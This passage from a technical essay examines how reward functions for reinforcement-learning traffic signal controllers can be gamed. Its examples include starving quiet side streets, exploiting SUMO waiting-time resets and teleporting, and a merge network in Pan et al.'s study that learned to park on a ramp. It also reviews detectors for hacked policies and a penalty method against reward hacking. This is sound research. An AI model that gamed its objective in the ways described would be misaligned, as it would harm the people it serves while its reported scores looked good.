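Starvation returns if side-street traffic increases to 0.03 cars a second. The next car then arrives after 33 seconds on average, so an interruption saves 33 points but still loses 37.5. The busier side street therefore never gets a green, because another car would reach its sensor too soon for the savings to exceed the loss.

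Both versions assume that a 10-second interruption always clears the side street, but it would not after a long red. If more than K cars remain after the green, the count does not fall, and the controller takes the penalty for the interruption without any gain. A longer green brings a much larger penalty, because the area of the triangle grows with the square of its width. Stopping the main road for 20 seconds carries a penalty of 150 points.

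With a complete count, K has no limit, so the penalty for ignoring a growing queue has no limit either. Permanent starvation is then never optimal in this model, as long as the main road has spare capacity and the controller gives enough weight to future rewards.

Some published rewards ignore short queues. *Large-scale Regional Traffic Signal Control Based on Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that is zero while a road's queue is below a threshold for light congestion. Above that threshold, the controller loses one point per queued vehicle, and above a second threshold it loses more. This directs the controller's effort to congested roads, but a short queue brings no penalty however long it lasts. If the threshold were five cars and one arrived every 50 seconds, the first driver would wait 200 seconds before the reward changed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used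 a plain sum over the lane sensors in Manchester, and mention that an earlier queue reward relied on thresholds.

### Vehicles that never enter the count

Even a long-range sensor can miss vehicles if the definition of a queue excludes them. SUMO counts a vehicle as halted only if its speed is below 0.1 metres a second. *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* (Liu and Gayah, 2022) uses this definition for one of the controllers it compares. A car creeping along a 300-metre approach at 0.2 metres a second would take 25 minutes and never be counted. Liu and Gayah's own controller uses delay, which they calculate from the distance each vehicle covers. On a road with a free speed of 20 metres a second, a car moving at 5 adds three-quarters of a second of delay every second but does not add to the queue. In theory, a controller rewarded for short queues could exploit this by keeping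 traffic crawling, but the studies discussed here do not report one that learned to.

Spillback removes vehicles from a junction's queue count. A 100-metre lane holds about 13 standing cars, so the fourteenth has to wait on the road upstream, where it may count toward another junction's reward or toward none. If the simulated network begins at the start of the lane, the simulator holds the car outside the network until there is room, and a queue measured on the road excludes it.

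The length of the road then acts as the limit K. With K = 13 and the other numbers as above, the limit does no harm, since the threshold is in the thousands. But if the main road has a permanent queue, a 10-second interruption leaves five more vehicles waiting there for as long as the queue lasts, so D has no upper bound and even a large K allows starvation. If the main road also fills to the edge of the measured area, both counts stay at their limits, and the reward is the same whatever the controller does.

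In *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Machine Learning*, Laval and Zhou (2019) found a related problem when they rewarded flow rather than short queues. Their grid of streets had no edges, so every vehicle stayed in the count. Controllers trained in light traffic did well at every level of congestion, but those trained with more than 75% of the road space occupied did very badly at every level. Laval and Zhou suspect that in a jammed network the roads ahead limit the flow so severely that good and bad timings pass the same number of vehicles. If so, the controllers failed to learn rather than gaming the reward. Laval and Zhou recommend leaving congested traffic out of training.

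They also criticise the custom of training in separate runs with a beginning and an end. A real signal operates indefinitely, and the controller deserves no credit for a junction that is empty because traffic has stopped arriving. Ending a run early can also create a loophole. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) sometimes stopped a run when the queues exceeded 100 vehicles, because an untrained controller cannot recover from such a jam. If the algorithm counts no penalties after that point, the controller can escape further penalties by causing a jam. Their trained controllers showed no sign of this, and an algorithm can avoid the problem by estimating the penalties that would have followed.

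### A short horizon with a complete count

If the count is complete but the controller discounts future rewards, the break-even discount factor for one car on the side street is about 0.97 per second, the same as with the throughput reward. The two match because, by the earlier equation, the discounted number of departures and the discounted number of vehicles present rank all policies in the same order.

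The two rewards differ when a penalty counts only some of the vehicles, as above, but both are sensitive to the horizon in this way. With a decision every 5 seconds and a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty for one waiting car is too small to justify interrupting main-road traffic, but the penalty for two is large enough. If a second car arrives 50 seconds after the first, the first driver waits less than a minute. Late at night there may be no second car, and the driver again depends on a gap in the main-road traffic.

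### Equal totals and unequal waits

Even with a complete count and a long horizon, a queue reward does not measure how waiting time is divided among drivers. The penalty is 60 points whether two drivers wait 30 seconds each or one waits 60 seconds while the other drives straight through. Raeis and Leon-Garcia point out that a queue reward can minimise total waiting time and still make some waits intolerably long, because it does not account for how long each vehicle has already waited.

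They tested this by adding the missing cost. In each second, a vehicle that has waited d seconds costs the controller

1 + α(2d − 1) points,

where α sets the weight of fairness. Because the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on add up to perfect squares, a vehicle that waits w seconds in total costs w + αw² points. At α = 0 this is the plain queue reward. At α = 2 the two 30-second waits cost 3,660 points together, and the single 60-second wait costs 7,260.

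The simulated junction had a major road with steady traffic and a minor road where vehicles arrived in bursts. During training, the controller with α = 2 had much lower 95th-percentile and maximum waits than the one with α = 0. Only the reward differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that leaving individual waits out of the reward caused some of the longest ones. The comparison does not show that the plain queue reward ever starved the minor road completely.

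Queue information can also help a side street. *A Simple Traffic Signal Control Using Queue Length Information* (2020) compares a rule-based, non-learning controller with ordinary vehicle actuation. The queue-based controller reduced delay, mostly on the side street. Actuated control gave that street at most 15 seconds of green, which was too little when its traffic increased, while the queue-based controller took time from the major street to stop the queue from growing. The side street benefited because its queue was long, so this method would not help a driver waiting alone. A higher maximum green would have helped the actuated signal too.

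### Squaring the queues

Some designers square each queue length before adding them up. Queues of 10 and 2 vehicles then give a penalty of 104 instead of 12, while two queues of 6 give 72. This discourages the controller from letting one queue grow very long, which can reduce the risk of spillback.

Squaring the queue length does less for a driver on a quiet street, because 1 squared is still 1. In the example above, stopping the main road for 10 seconds produces a queue of up to three vehicles, and squaring that queue raises the penalty for the interruption from 37.5 points to 75. When a single car arrives on the quiet street every 50 seconds, the plain queue reward favors serving each one. Under the squared reward, the average penalty is 1.5 points a second for serving each car and 1.25 for waiting until a second car arrives, so the first driver waits an extra 50 seconds. In the Manchester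 comparison, squaring made almost no difference to the average wait, and the researchers did not publish the waits on each road.

### Pressure and the max-pressure guarantee

Pressure adds information about the roads beyond the junction. Max-pressure control uses it in a fixed rule that involves no learning. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace the idea to a method for sending data packets through radio networks, which researchers adapted to traffic signals from 2012. At regular intervals, the controller does the following:

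1. For each movement, it subtracts the vehicles on the road ahead from the vehicles waiting to enter it. If the road ahead splits into several queues, it weights each one by the share of traffic that turns that way.
2. It multiplies the result by the movement's saturation flow.
3. It adds up these products for each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

Suppose 8 vehicles wait on the main road and 7 stand on the road ahead, while 3 wait on the side street and the road beyond is empty. With equal saturation flows, the side street gets the green because it has 3 more vehicles waiting than on the road ahead, while the main road has only 1 more.

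The rule is closely related to squared queues. If c vehicles move from a queue of x to a queue of y, the sum of the squares changes by

−2c(x − y) + 2c².

When the queues are long, the first term dominates, so the phase with the highest pressure is roughly the one that reduces the squared queues fastest. Varaiya used this in a 2013 proof, which Al Asif and colleagues summarise. For any demand that some signal plan could serve with a little capacity to spare, the expected change in the sum of squares during one step is at most

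k − ε × total number of vehicles,

where k and ε are positive constants. Once the total exceeds k/ε, the sum of squares tends to fall, and the long-run average number of vehicles cannot be greater than k/ε.

Max-pressure control keeps average queues bounded whenever any controller could, a property called maximum stability. It needs no demand forecast or central computer, only vehicle counts from the adjacent roads, their saturation flows and the turning shares.

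The proof assumes that roads can hold any number of vehicles. On real roads, the rule can give green to traffic that has no room to move forward. If 30 vehicles are waiting to enter a road that is full with 20, their pressure is still 10, so they get the green over a side street with a pressure of 6. No vehicles move, so the counts stay the same and the rule keeps giving the same traffic the green until the road ahead clears.

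Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013) identified this failure in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* and proposed a pressure that depends on how full each road is. Al Asif and colleagues explain that dividing each queue by the road's capacity would be unfair in another way, because one car on a short road would count for more than one on a long road. Gregoire and colleagues therefore designed a curve that treats all roads alike when they are nearly empty and makes pressure rise faster as they fill up.

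Zhang, Xie and Deng, in *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, propose a simpler rule that serves the phase with the longest total queue. At a single junction with clear exits, this is identical to max-pressure control. They claim the rule also keeps a whole network stable, but their proof bounds each queue by the number of vehicles that fit in the lane, which holds for any controller, including one that never changes phase.

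### Pressure as a reward

A learning controller can use pressure as its reward, and Zhang, Xie and Deng report that an earlier design called PressLight did better with pressure than with queue length. The max-pressure guarantee does not extend to such a controller, because the proof covers only the max-pressure rule and a trained network may not follow it. The penalty for one car on a side street with a clear road ahead is one point under either reward, so the examples above apply to both.

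Adding up pressure over a network can also hide queues. Under the definition that subtracts downstream queues from upstream ones, each road between two junctions counts once as an entrance and once as an exit. If all the controllers are trained on the network total, these roads cancel out, and only the roads at the edges remain. A queue in the middle of the network then does not affect the reward until it blocks traffic at the edge. Rewarding each controller for its own junction, or adding up absolute differences, avoids the cancellation.

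### A quiet movement under max-pressure control

Maximum stability limits the average number of vehicles in the network, but a car that waits forever adds only one to that number. Liu and Gayah note that approaches with little traffic can have arbitrarily long delays under the original rule because their queues are short. The rule also counts moving vehicles, which makes the problem worse.

In another hypothetical example, a 300-metre main-road approach carries 0.3 vehicles a second at 15 metres a second. Each vehicle takes 20 seconds to cover it, so about 6 are on the approach at any time even if none has to stop. If the exits are clear and the saturation flows are equal, the side street needs 7 cars to get a green light. With one arriving every 50 seconds, the first driver waits five minutes. A rule that counted only stopped vehicles would give that driver a green light at once, since the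 main road would have no queue.

Allowing for lost time can lengthen the wait. The original rule ignores the seconds lost when the phase changes, and Liu and Gayah correct this by reducing the saturation flow of every phase that does not already have green. With a decision every 6 seconds and 3 seconds of lost time, this correction halves the side street's pressure. The side street now needs 13 cars to get a green, and the first driver waits ten minutes. Liu and Gayah warn that the signal will rarely change if the interval between decisions is too short, and they used simulations to choose a suitable interval.

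If cars keep arriving on the side street, its queue eventually grows long enough to get a green, but a driver with nobody behind may never get one while the main road stays busy. Engineers of wireless networks call this the last packet problem. *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* (2010) solves it by ranking packets by how long they have been delayed instead of how many are waiting, which removes the starvation without reducing the traffic that the network can carry. For road traffic, *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), one of the first papers to apply back-pressure to signals, leaves serving every flow within a set time to future work.

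Simulations have since confirmed the problem. Al Asif and colleagues describe SUMO tests by Robbennolt and colleagues (2022) in which phases with little demand had excessive delays under the original rule. Limiting the time between greens reduced those delays, and average delay was still lower than with phases in a fixed order. Barman and Levin (2022) kept a fixed order but skipped phases that had no vehicles waiting. Skipping reduced the delay in the worst lane, although the original rule generally had the lowest average delay. Comparing only averages would therefore have favoured the original rule, even though it can leave a quiet movement waiting.

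Switching from queues to delay helps only if the controller counts delay accumulated over earlier intervals. Liu and Gayah's 2022 rule uses only the delay from the most recent interval, so a car that has waited ten minutes has no more weight than one that has just stopped. According to Al Asif and colleagues, movements with little traffic could still have very long delays under this rule. In 2023, Liu and Gayah changed it to include all the delay since each vehicle entered the road. They tested the new version in simulation but did not prove maximum stability.

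Limited sensing is a problem here too. *Transit-MP* (2025) describes a max-pressure controller that receives data only from connected vehicles, which transmit their positions. When few vehicles are connected, a movement can have a queue but no measured pressure, and the paper calls the result queue starvation. If one vehicle in twenty is connected and a vehicle arrives every 50 seconds, the controller would take about 17 minutes on average to detect the queue. A modified version raises the pressure of an unserved movement until it is the highest at the junction. The paper proves that, for any demand the network can serve, this version eventually serves every movement, even when few vehicles are connected.

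## Rewarding less waiting, less delay or less braking

Unlike a queue reward, a waiting-time reward can penalise one long wait more than several short ones that add up to the same time. Suppose that every second, the controller loses one point for each second that each standing vehicle has waited so far. For a car that stands for w seconds, it loses 1 + 2 + … + w points, or about w²/2. It therefore loses about 1,800 points for one 60-second wait, but only about 900 in total for two 30-second waits.

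This should also help the lone driver on the side street. In the earlier example, serving that driver stops the main road for 10 seconds. Seven or eight vehicles wait up to 10 seconds each, for a total penalty of 125 points. With the same short horizon as before (a discount factor of 0.8 every 5 seconds), serving the car is better than ignoring it once it has stood for about 7 seconds, because its waiting-time penalty keeps growing.

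The argument assumes a clock that keeps running until the car has crossed the junction. In SUMO, the most obvious clock does not.

### When the clock restarts

SUMO's *Command 0xa4*, a reference page for programs that read data from the simulator, lists three quantities that a designer might use:

| Name in SUMO | What it measures for each vehicle |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | Seconds of standing without a break |
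| Accumulated waiting time | Seconds of standing within the last 100 seconds (the user can change this period) |
| Time loss | Total time lost so far |

According to SUMO's documentation, a vehicle's waiting time resets to zero when it moves faster than 0.1 metres a second. A reply on SUMO's mailing list, *How to calculate the sojourn time of à vehicle on a lane* (2022), warns that users have to keep their own records for a vehicle that waits through more than one cycle.

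Suppose ten cars have each stood in a side street for 60 seconds, for a recorded total of 600 seconds. The controller gives them a green just long enough for one car. The other nine roll forward one place and stop again, which resets their recorded waiting to zero, although they have waited 540 seconds between them. If drivers may turn right on red from that lane, the same thing happens without a green, because each car that leaves lets those behind it roll forward.

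A controller could exploit this at a junction too busy to clear its queues. Suppose one lane on each of two roads is always full with 13 cars, and a road's clocks stay at zero during its green and run during its red. As before, each phase change loses 5 seconds and a moving queue releases one car every 2 seconds.

| Useful green per road | Cycle | Vehicles served per hour | Average recorded wait | Points lost per second |
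|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 60 seconds | 1,500 | 10.2 seconds | 265 |
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 1,200 | 6.7 seconds | 173 |
| 2 seconds | 14 seconds | 514 | 5.1 seconds | 134 |

The shortest greens halve the penalty but serve only about a third as many vehicles. *Adaptive Traffic Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a minimum green to prevent flickering. This also limits the loss of throughput, but the shortest permitted green still scores best. In lighter traffic the incentive to use short greens disappears, because the 60-second cycle would clear most of the 26 cars.

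Published controllers measure waiting time differently. In *Intelligent Traffic Light via Policy-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the waiting time resets to zero as soon as a vehicle starts to move. *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (2021) describes a counter that rises by 1 at each step while a car is below 2 miles an hour and falls by 0.4 at each step when it is faster. A brief green barely reduces this count. A car that has stood for 60 steps and then moves for three still has a count of 58.8.

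That second reward has a different weakness. It penalises the average count instead of the sum, so heavy main-road traffic dilutes the penalty for a long wait on the side street. One car with a count of 100 gives an average of 20 among four cars that have just arrived, but only 5 among nineteen.

### The nearest thing to an observed case

In *Exploring the effects of different reward functions on the TSCA learning process*, a student project at McGill University, Kristensen (2019) planned to compare twelve rewards at a simulated four-arm junction but had time to train only three controllers, once each. One learned from queue length, one from average delay and one from average squared delay. He measured delay with a SUMO function that reset each car's clock whenever the queue moved up one place, and discovered the mistake only after training.

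The controller with the squared-delay reward kept the roads almost completely full for roughly the first hundred rounds of training. Kristensen believes this was largely because it received "a huge reward for flickering the green light" and switching straight back. The calculation above shows such an incentive can exist when the roads are full.

However, he published no signal timings, and a controller that had failed to learn could have produced the same queues. Even the controller with the correctly measured queue reward did only slightly better than a signal that always stays green in one direction. No study appears to have documented the reset loophole more firmly by recording the green times and comparing the results with those from a clock that keeps running.

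### Waits that stop counting

A short move does not reset a car's accumulated waiting time, but the measure covers only the last 100 seconds, so a car that has stood for ten minutes has the same value as one that has stood for 100 seconds. SUMO also has a feature called teleporting, which removes the waiting car altogether.

If the first vehicle at a junction stands for longer than a set time, 300 seconds by default, SUMO treats the traffic as gridlocked and moves the vehicle to the next free stretch of its route. If that stretch has no room, the vehicle travels on invisibly until there is space for it or it reaches the end of its route. The rule also applies to vehicles waiting at a red light. Mirko (2025) confirmed to a user on the SUMO mailing list that there is no option to exclude waiting caused by signals.

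Both features can reverse what a waiting-time reward favours. Suppose two busy roads take turns at a junction during the last half-hour of the rush. Together they discharge 0.4 vehicles a second, and each vehicle stands for 60 seconds before it crosses. One car is waiting in a left-turn lane with its own phase. Serving it takes 10 seconds, so the 720 vehicles that cross afterwards each stand for 70 seconds instead of 60. By the w²/2 rule, this adds 650 points to the penalty for each vehicle, or 468,000 in total.

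Without discounting, the cost of ignoring the left-turning car until the end of the rush depends on how SUMO records its wait:

| Record of the car's wait | Points lost by ignoring it |
|---|---|
| Every second counts, no teleporting | 1,620,000 |
| Only the last 100 seconds count, no teleporting | 175,000 |
| Every second counts, teleporting after 300 seconds | 45,000 |

With a full record, the controller is penalized far less for serving the driver than for ignoring them. With either of the other two, it gets a higher reward by keeping the lane on red throughout. It can learn this without any information about teleporting, because the effect on the reward appears in its training data.

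The problem would barely show in the results. After five minutes the car continues its trip, so it adds one moderately long wait to the average. The rule of thumb in the mailing-list thread *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021) is to tolerate teleports in large simulations if they affect less than 0.1% of traffic. One car in an hour's traffic of 1,440 is 0.07%. Jakob (2019) explains in *question about tripInfo* that SUMO's trip records include only vehicles that entered the network, so those that never got onto a full road are missing too.

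A user can switch teleporting off by setting the time limit to a negative number, but a gridlocked simulation then stays gridlocked. The user who started the 2021 thread had done this and found that traffic at several roundabouts no longer moved. As with the reset, there seems to be no published case of a controller learning to exploit teleporting.

### Rewarding the change in delay

Many designers reward the improvement since the last decision instead of penalising the current total. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) writes this as

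reward = W(before the action) − W(after the action),

where W adds up the time that every vehicle now on the approaches has stood since it got there. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the change in waiting time. The same arithmetic applies if W measures delay.

When the controller adds up these rewards, each W between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only the first and the last remain. Suppose four cars have each waited 10 seconds, so W starts at 40. Decisions are 10 seconds apart, no other cars arrive, and a green clears all four.

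| Plan | W at the start and after each of four decisions | Rewards | Undiscounted total | Total at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve at the first decision | 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +40, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Serve at the fourth decision | 40, 80, 120, 160, 0 | −40, −40, −40, +160 | 40 | 8.2 |
| Never serve | 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 | −40, −40, −40, −40 | −160 | −137.6 |

Without discounting, the first two plans score the same, although the cars wait 30 seconds longer under the second. The controller loses a point for each second a car stands and gets all those points back when the car leaves. A car that has come and gone therefore adds nothing to the total, however long it waited.

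Discounting removes the tie because the losses come before the repayment and so keep more of their weight. Over an unlimited future,

discounted total = W₀ − (1 − γ) × (W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …),

where γ is the discount factor and the subscripts number the decisions. The starting value W₀ is fixed, so this reward ranks all plans in the same order as a direct penalty on W with the same discount factor. It therefore keeps the loopholes of whatever clock W uses, including the reset.

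The factor (1 − γ) makes the differences small when the controller gives the future a lot of weight. Serving the four cars at the first decision instead of the fourth is worth about 32 points at a discount factor of 0.9 but less than 4 at 0.99, while individual rewards still range from −40 to +160. This may make learning harder. In Manchester, using the change in delay as the reward led to longer average waits than using delay itself at all three levels of demand.

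The cancelling depends on W leaving out departed vehicles. If W included their delay, W could never fall, and each reward would be minus the delay added since the last decision. The undiscounted total would then be minus drivers' total delay, which is much closer to what an authority wants to reduce.

The times at which the controller reads W also matter. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2017) uses the time since each vehicle entered the road, which creeping forward does not reset, and reads it at the start and end of each green. If the reward is the difference between those two readings, it leaves out the seconds between one green and the next. With 20 cars present and 5 seconds between greens, 100 seconds of waiting go unpenalized at each phase change. The controller still gets credit for those seconds when the cars leave, so without discounting it could raise its total reward by changing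 phase more often.

### A reward with a term for each problem

Another approach is to add a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour. An early example is the work of Van der Pol and Oliehoek (2016), in *Coordinated Deep Reinforcement Learners for Traffic Light Control*. Samad, in *Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control*, a thesis proposal supervised by Oliehoek, describes a weighted sum of this kind with terms for delay, emergency stops, teleports and switches of the signal, and also mentions waiting time. What each term can prevent follows from what it counts:

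| Term | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|
| Delay | Making traffic crawl without quite stopping |
| Waiting time | Leaving vehicles standing |
| Emergency stops | Changing the signal so abruptly that drivers have to brake hard |
| Teleports | Leaving a car at red until the simulator removes it |
| Switches | Flickering between phases |

A term works only if its weight is large enough. In the left-turn example with teleporting, the controller loses 45,000 points if it ignores the car and 468,000 if it serves it, so a teleport penalty would have to exceed 423,000 points to change the controller's choice. A longer rush hour would require a larger penalty, so a weight that works at one junction may fail at another.

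Samad (2020), in *Multi Agent Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Different Traffic Demands*, the finished thesis, keeps only two of the terms:

reward = −0.5 × total normalised delay − 0.5 × total waiting time.

Normalised delay is 1 minus the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the maximum allowed speed, so it is 1 for a standing car and 0 for one at full speed. The equal weights are misleading, because a car that has stood for 60 seconds adds half a point to the penalty for delay and 30 points for waiting. The waiting term dominates whenever cars stand for long, and how waiting time is measured then largely determines what the controller learns. Without the teleport term, the reward also doesn't directly penalise leaving a car until SUMO removes it.

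### Less braking, more carbon dioxide

Penalising braking is appealing because smooth traffic usually burns less fuel. In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) tested whether several such rewards lead to low carbon dioxide emissions.

Their SUMO junction had two incoming lanes and two phases, north–south and east–west. A deep Q-learning controller chose a phase every 5 seconds, with 2 seconds of yellow at each change and a discount factor of 0.99. Each training run was a series of simulated hours. In one traffic scenario, demand stayed constant at about the junction's capacity, while in the other it varied and temporarily exceeded capacity.

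For each reward, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, to compare the controller's score in each simulated hour with that hour's emissions. A good reward should have a correlation close to −1, meaning that hours with higher scores tended to have lower emissions. Ignoring ties, the correlation can be converted into the share of pairs of hours in which the higher-scoring hour had lower emissions.

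| Reward | Rank correlation with emissions | Pairs ranked the right way |
|---|---|---|
| Short queues and little braking | −0.89 | 95% |
| High speed | −0.83 | 92% |
| Short queues | −0.36 | 68% |
| Little braking | +0.51 | 25% |

The braking reward pointed in the wrong direction. When the controller scored better, emissions were usually higher, and training brought no reduction in them.

A likely reason is that stopped cars do not brake. Each lane was 250 metres long, enough for about 33 standing cars. If one road stays on red for an hour, about 33 drivers brake once and fill the lane, while drivers on the green road do not need to brake. In the constant-traffic scenario, about 720 cars an hour headed for each lane. If an ordinary signal stopped half of them, drivers would brake to a halt about 720 times an hour across the two lanes. Keeping one road on green would cut that to about 33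 in the first hour, but the cars stopped on the other road would sit idling.

Schumacher and colleagues do not describe the signal timings, so this explanation remains a guess. They did add a missing cost, which is the most direct test for reward gaming. When the reward also penalised queues, emissions fell to the lowest level of any reward they compared. This fits the idea that the controller had been reducing braking by letting cars stand, but it is not conclusive. The score and emissions were moving the wrong way only on average, and noisy learning may have contributed.

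The combination's performance also depended on its weights. Schumacher and colleagues tried nine mixtures of queues and braking and trained six controllers on each. Equal weights worked best in both traffic scenarios, and mixtures close to either extreme did about as badly as a single reward. Combining queues with speed failed unless the weight on queues was close to zero, even though speed worked well alone. The researchers could not predict which combinations would work from how each reward did alone.

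Second, they found that rewarding the true objective directly also failed. A controller penalised for carbon dioxide emissions improved during the first simulated hour and then stopped improving, with higher emissions than the controller rewarded for speed. This reward's correlation with emissions was −1 by definition, so there was no gap between the two to exploit, but the reward was hard to learn from. Jansen (2020), in *Reward Definitions in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, likewise names two main requirements for a reward, that it match the final goal and that the controller be able to learn from it.

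The training set-up may have caused some of this difficulty. Schumacher and colleagues trained for about 21,800 steps and updated the copy of the network that estimates future rewards every 10,000 steps. If both figures count decisions, the copy changed only twice. Before the first update, the copy was untrained, so the controller could learn little beyond the next reward. Each update let it take into account rewards roughly one decision further ahead. By the end of training, it would have covered about 15 seconds, despite the discount factor of 0.99. Over such a short period, giving a queue a green light can look like a mistake, because the cars burn extra fuel as they pull away and the saving from less idling comes later.

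## Rewarding average speed

Speed worked well as a reward at Schumacher and colleagues' junction, and average speed multiplied by demand was the best reward in the Manchester comparison. But average speed was also the reward in the best-documented case of reward gaming in simulated traffic. The learning program in that case drives cars rather than setting signals, so only part of the result applies to a junction.

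Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a model of human driving, and a neural network drove the others. When the researchers rewarded a high average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

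### Why stopping one car raises the average

Suppose twenty cars drive along the highway at 30 metres a second while one car stands on the ramp. The average speed of all twenty-one cars is 20 × 30 ÷ 21, or 28.6 metres a second. If the car merges and all twenty-one slow to 25, the average is 25. At that moment, keeping the car on the ramp earns the higher reward.

The slowdown after a merge doesn't last, though. If it is over in 20 seconds and everyone then drives at 30, merging lowers the average speed by 3.6 metres a second for 20 seconds and raises it by 1.4 after that. The gain makes up for the loss after about another 50 seconds. A controller would therefore merge if it gave enough weight to the future, which in this example means a discount factor above about 0.983 per second.

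As more cars arrive on the ramp, one stopped car at the front prevents more slowdowns, because each car behind it would slow the highway again by merging. But the queued cars also stand still and lower the average speed. With four cars on the ramp the average is 25, and with five it is 24. If constant merging kept the highway at 25, blocking the ramp would produce a lower average than merging once a fifth car joined the queue. On a ramp with room for only three cars, blocking would always produce the higher average, because the simulator holds later arrivals outside the network, where they don't count, and the average stays at 26.1.

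Average speed is closely related to delay. In one second, a car driving at speed v on a road with a limit of V adds 1 − v/V seconds of delay, so

average of (speed ÷ limit) = 1 − (delay added per second ÷ number of vehicles present).

With a limit of 30, the stopped car adds one second of delay per second. During the slowdown, the twenty-one merging and merged cars together add 3.5 seconds of delay per second. Holding the car back briefly can therefore save time overall, and a considerate driver might do it. Waiting becomes gaming when the car stays stopped after the point where merging would save more time than it loses, or when the average leaves out the drivers who lose the most time.

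### Four rewards for the same traffic

Pan and colleagues used Flow, a simulator built on SUMO. Its human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. For each car it controls, the network receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front and behind, then sets the car's acceleration. It receives no information about a third car waiting on the ramp, or about how long any car has been there.

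Besides the merge, the researchers simulated a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The network controlled one to four cars there, among ten to twenty human drivers. In both settings, the true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. The researchers wrote four proxy rewards, each with a deliberate mistake, and trained networks of many sizes on them.

| Proxy reward | Mistake | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden change? |
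|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
| Uses average speed instead of commute time | Wrong quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong area | Yes | Yes |

Queue sensors that cover only the first few metres of a side street measure too little of the road. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

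In the three harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once the networks passed a certain size, while the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a physics term unrelated to signal phases. On the ramp, the cars controlled by networks above that size parked instead of merging. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little sign of the drop.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that network size is an imperfect measure of ability, so they also tried other ways of making a controller more capable. In the traffic task, they kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. Smaller steps gave the car finer control, but they left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. Nobody could have seen from the proxy reward alone that the driving now served people worse.

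Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs, using networks from early in training and networks at their highest proxy reward. Most of the pairs they tested had a clear positive correlation, and gaming occurred in some of these despite this. The exception was average speed at the merge, which had a negative correlation with the true reward.

### Trying to detect the parked car

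In practice, commute times may go unmeasured while the controller runs, so Pan and colleagues tested whether software could recognise a bad policy from its actions alone. A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose an action in each situation, and here it is the trained network. One of the researchers labelled a collection of policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and left out the ambiguous ones.

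Each detector compared the unknown policy with a trusted one, a fairly small network that behaved acceptably. For the average-speed task, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. Every ten steps, the detector compared how likely the two policies were to choose each acceleration in the situation the unknown policy had reached. It then reduced these differences to one score for the whole run, either their average or their range.

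Each percentage below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Both detectors measure differences with the Hellinger distance, a standard formula.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 76% |
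| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 74% |

The average difference was the better score in three of the four tasks but nearly useless in the parked-car task, where it correctly ranked 62 of the 112 possible pairings of 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies. The range did better on that task but poorly on the one where the reward covered only the area near the merge. An operator would need to know which mistake the reward contained before choosing a detector, and could then correct the reward instead.

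These samples are small, and leaving out the ambiguous policies made the task easier than it would be in practice. The labels also compare policies with one another, so a policy labeled problematic is not necessarily worse than human driving.

### A penalty for unusual driving

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied the same merge and tried to prevent the gaming. They start from a base policy, an existing way of doing the job that people already accept. They call a reward a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Average speed is a proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. Reward hacking, their name for reward gaming, occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

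The correlation holds for ordinary driving, in which people hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently. It no longer applies once training has led a car to do so. This probably also explains why Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for the same reward, because they measured it on driving by their own networks rather than by people.

Any claim that a policy gamed its reward needs a fair comparison, and the base policy provides one. However, the definition doesn't take into account why the trained policy did worse, so a network that had simply failed to learn would also count as hacking its reward if it drove worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem when they classify rewards, because they call a proxy hackable only if a policy that maximises it perfectly would do worse than the base policy.

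Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for getting into situations that are rare under the base policy. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − λ × √χ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

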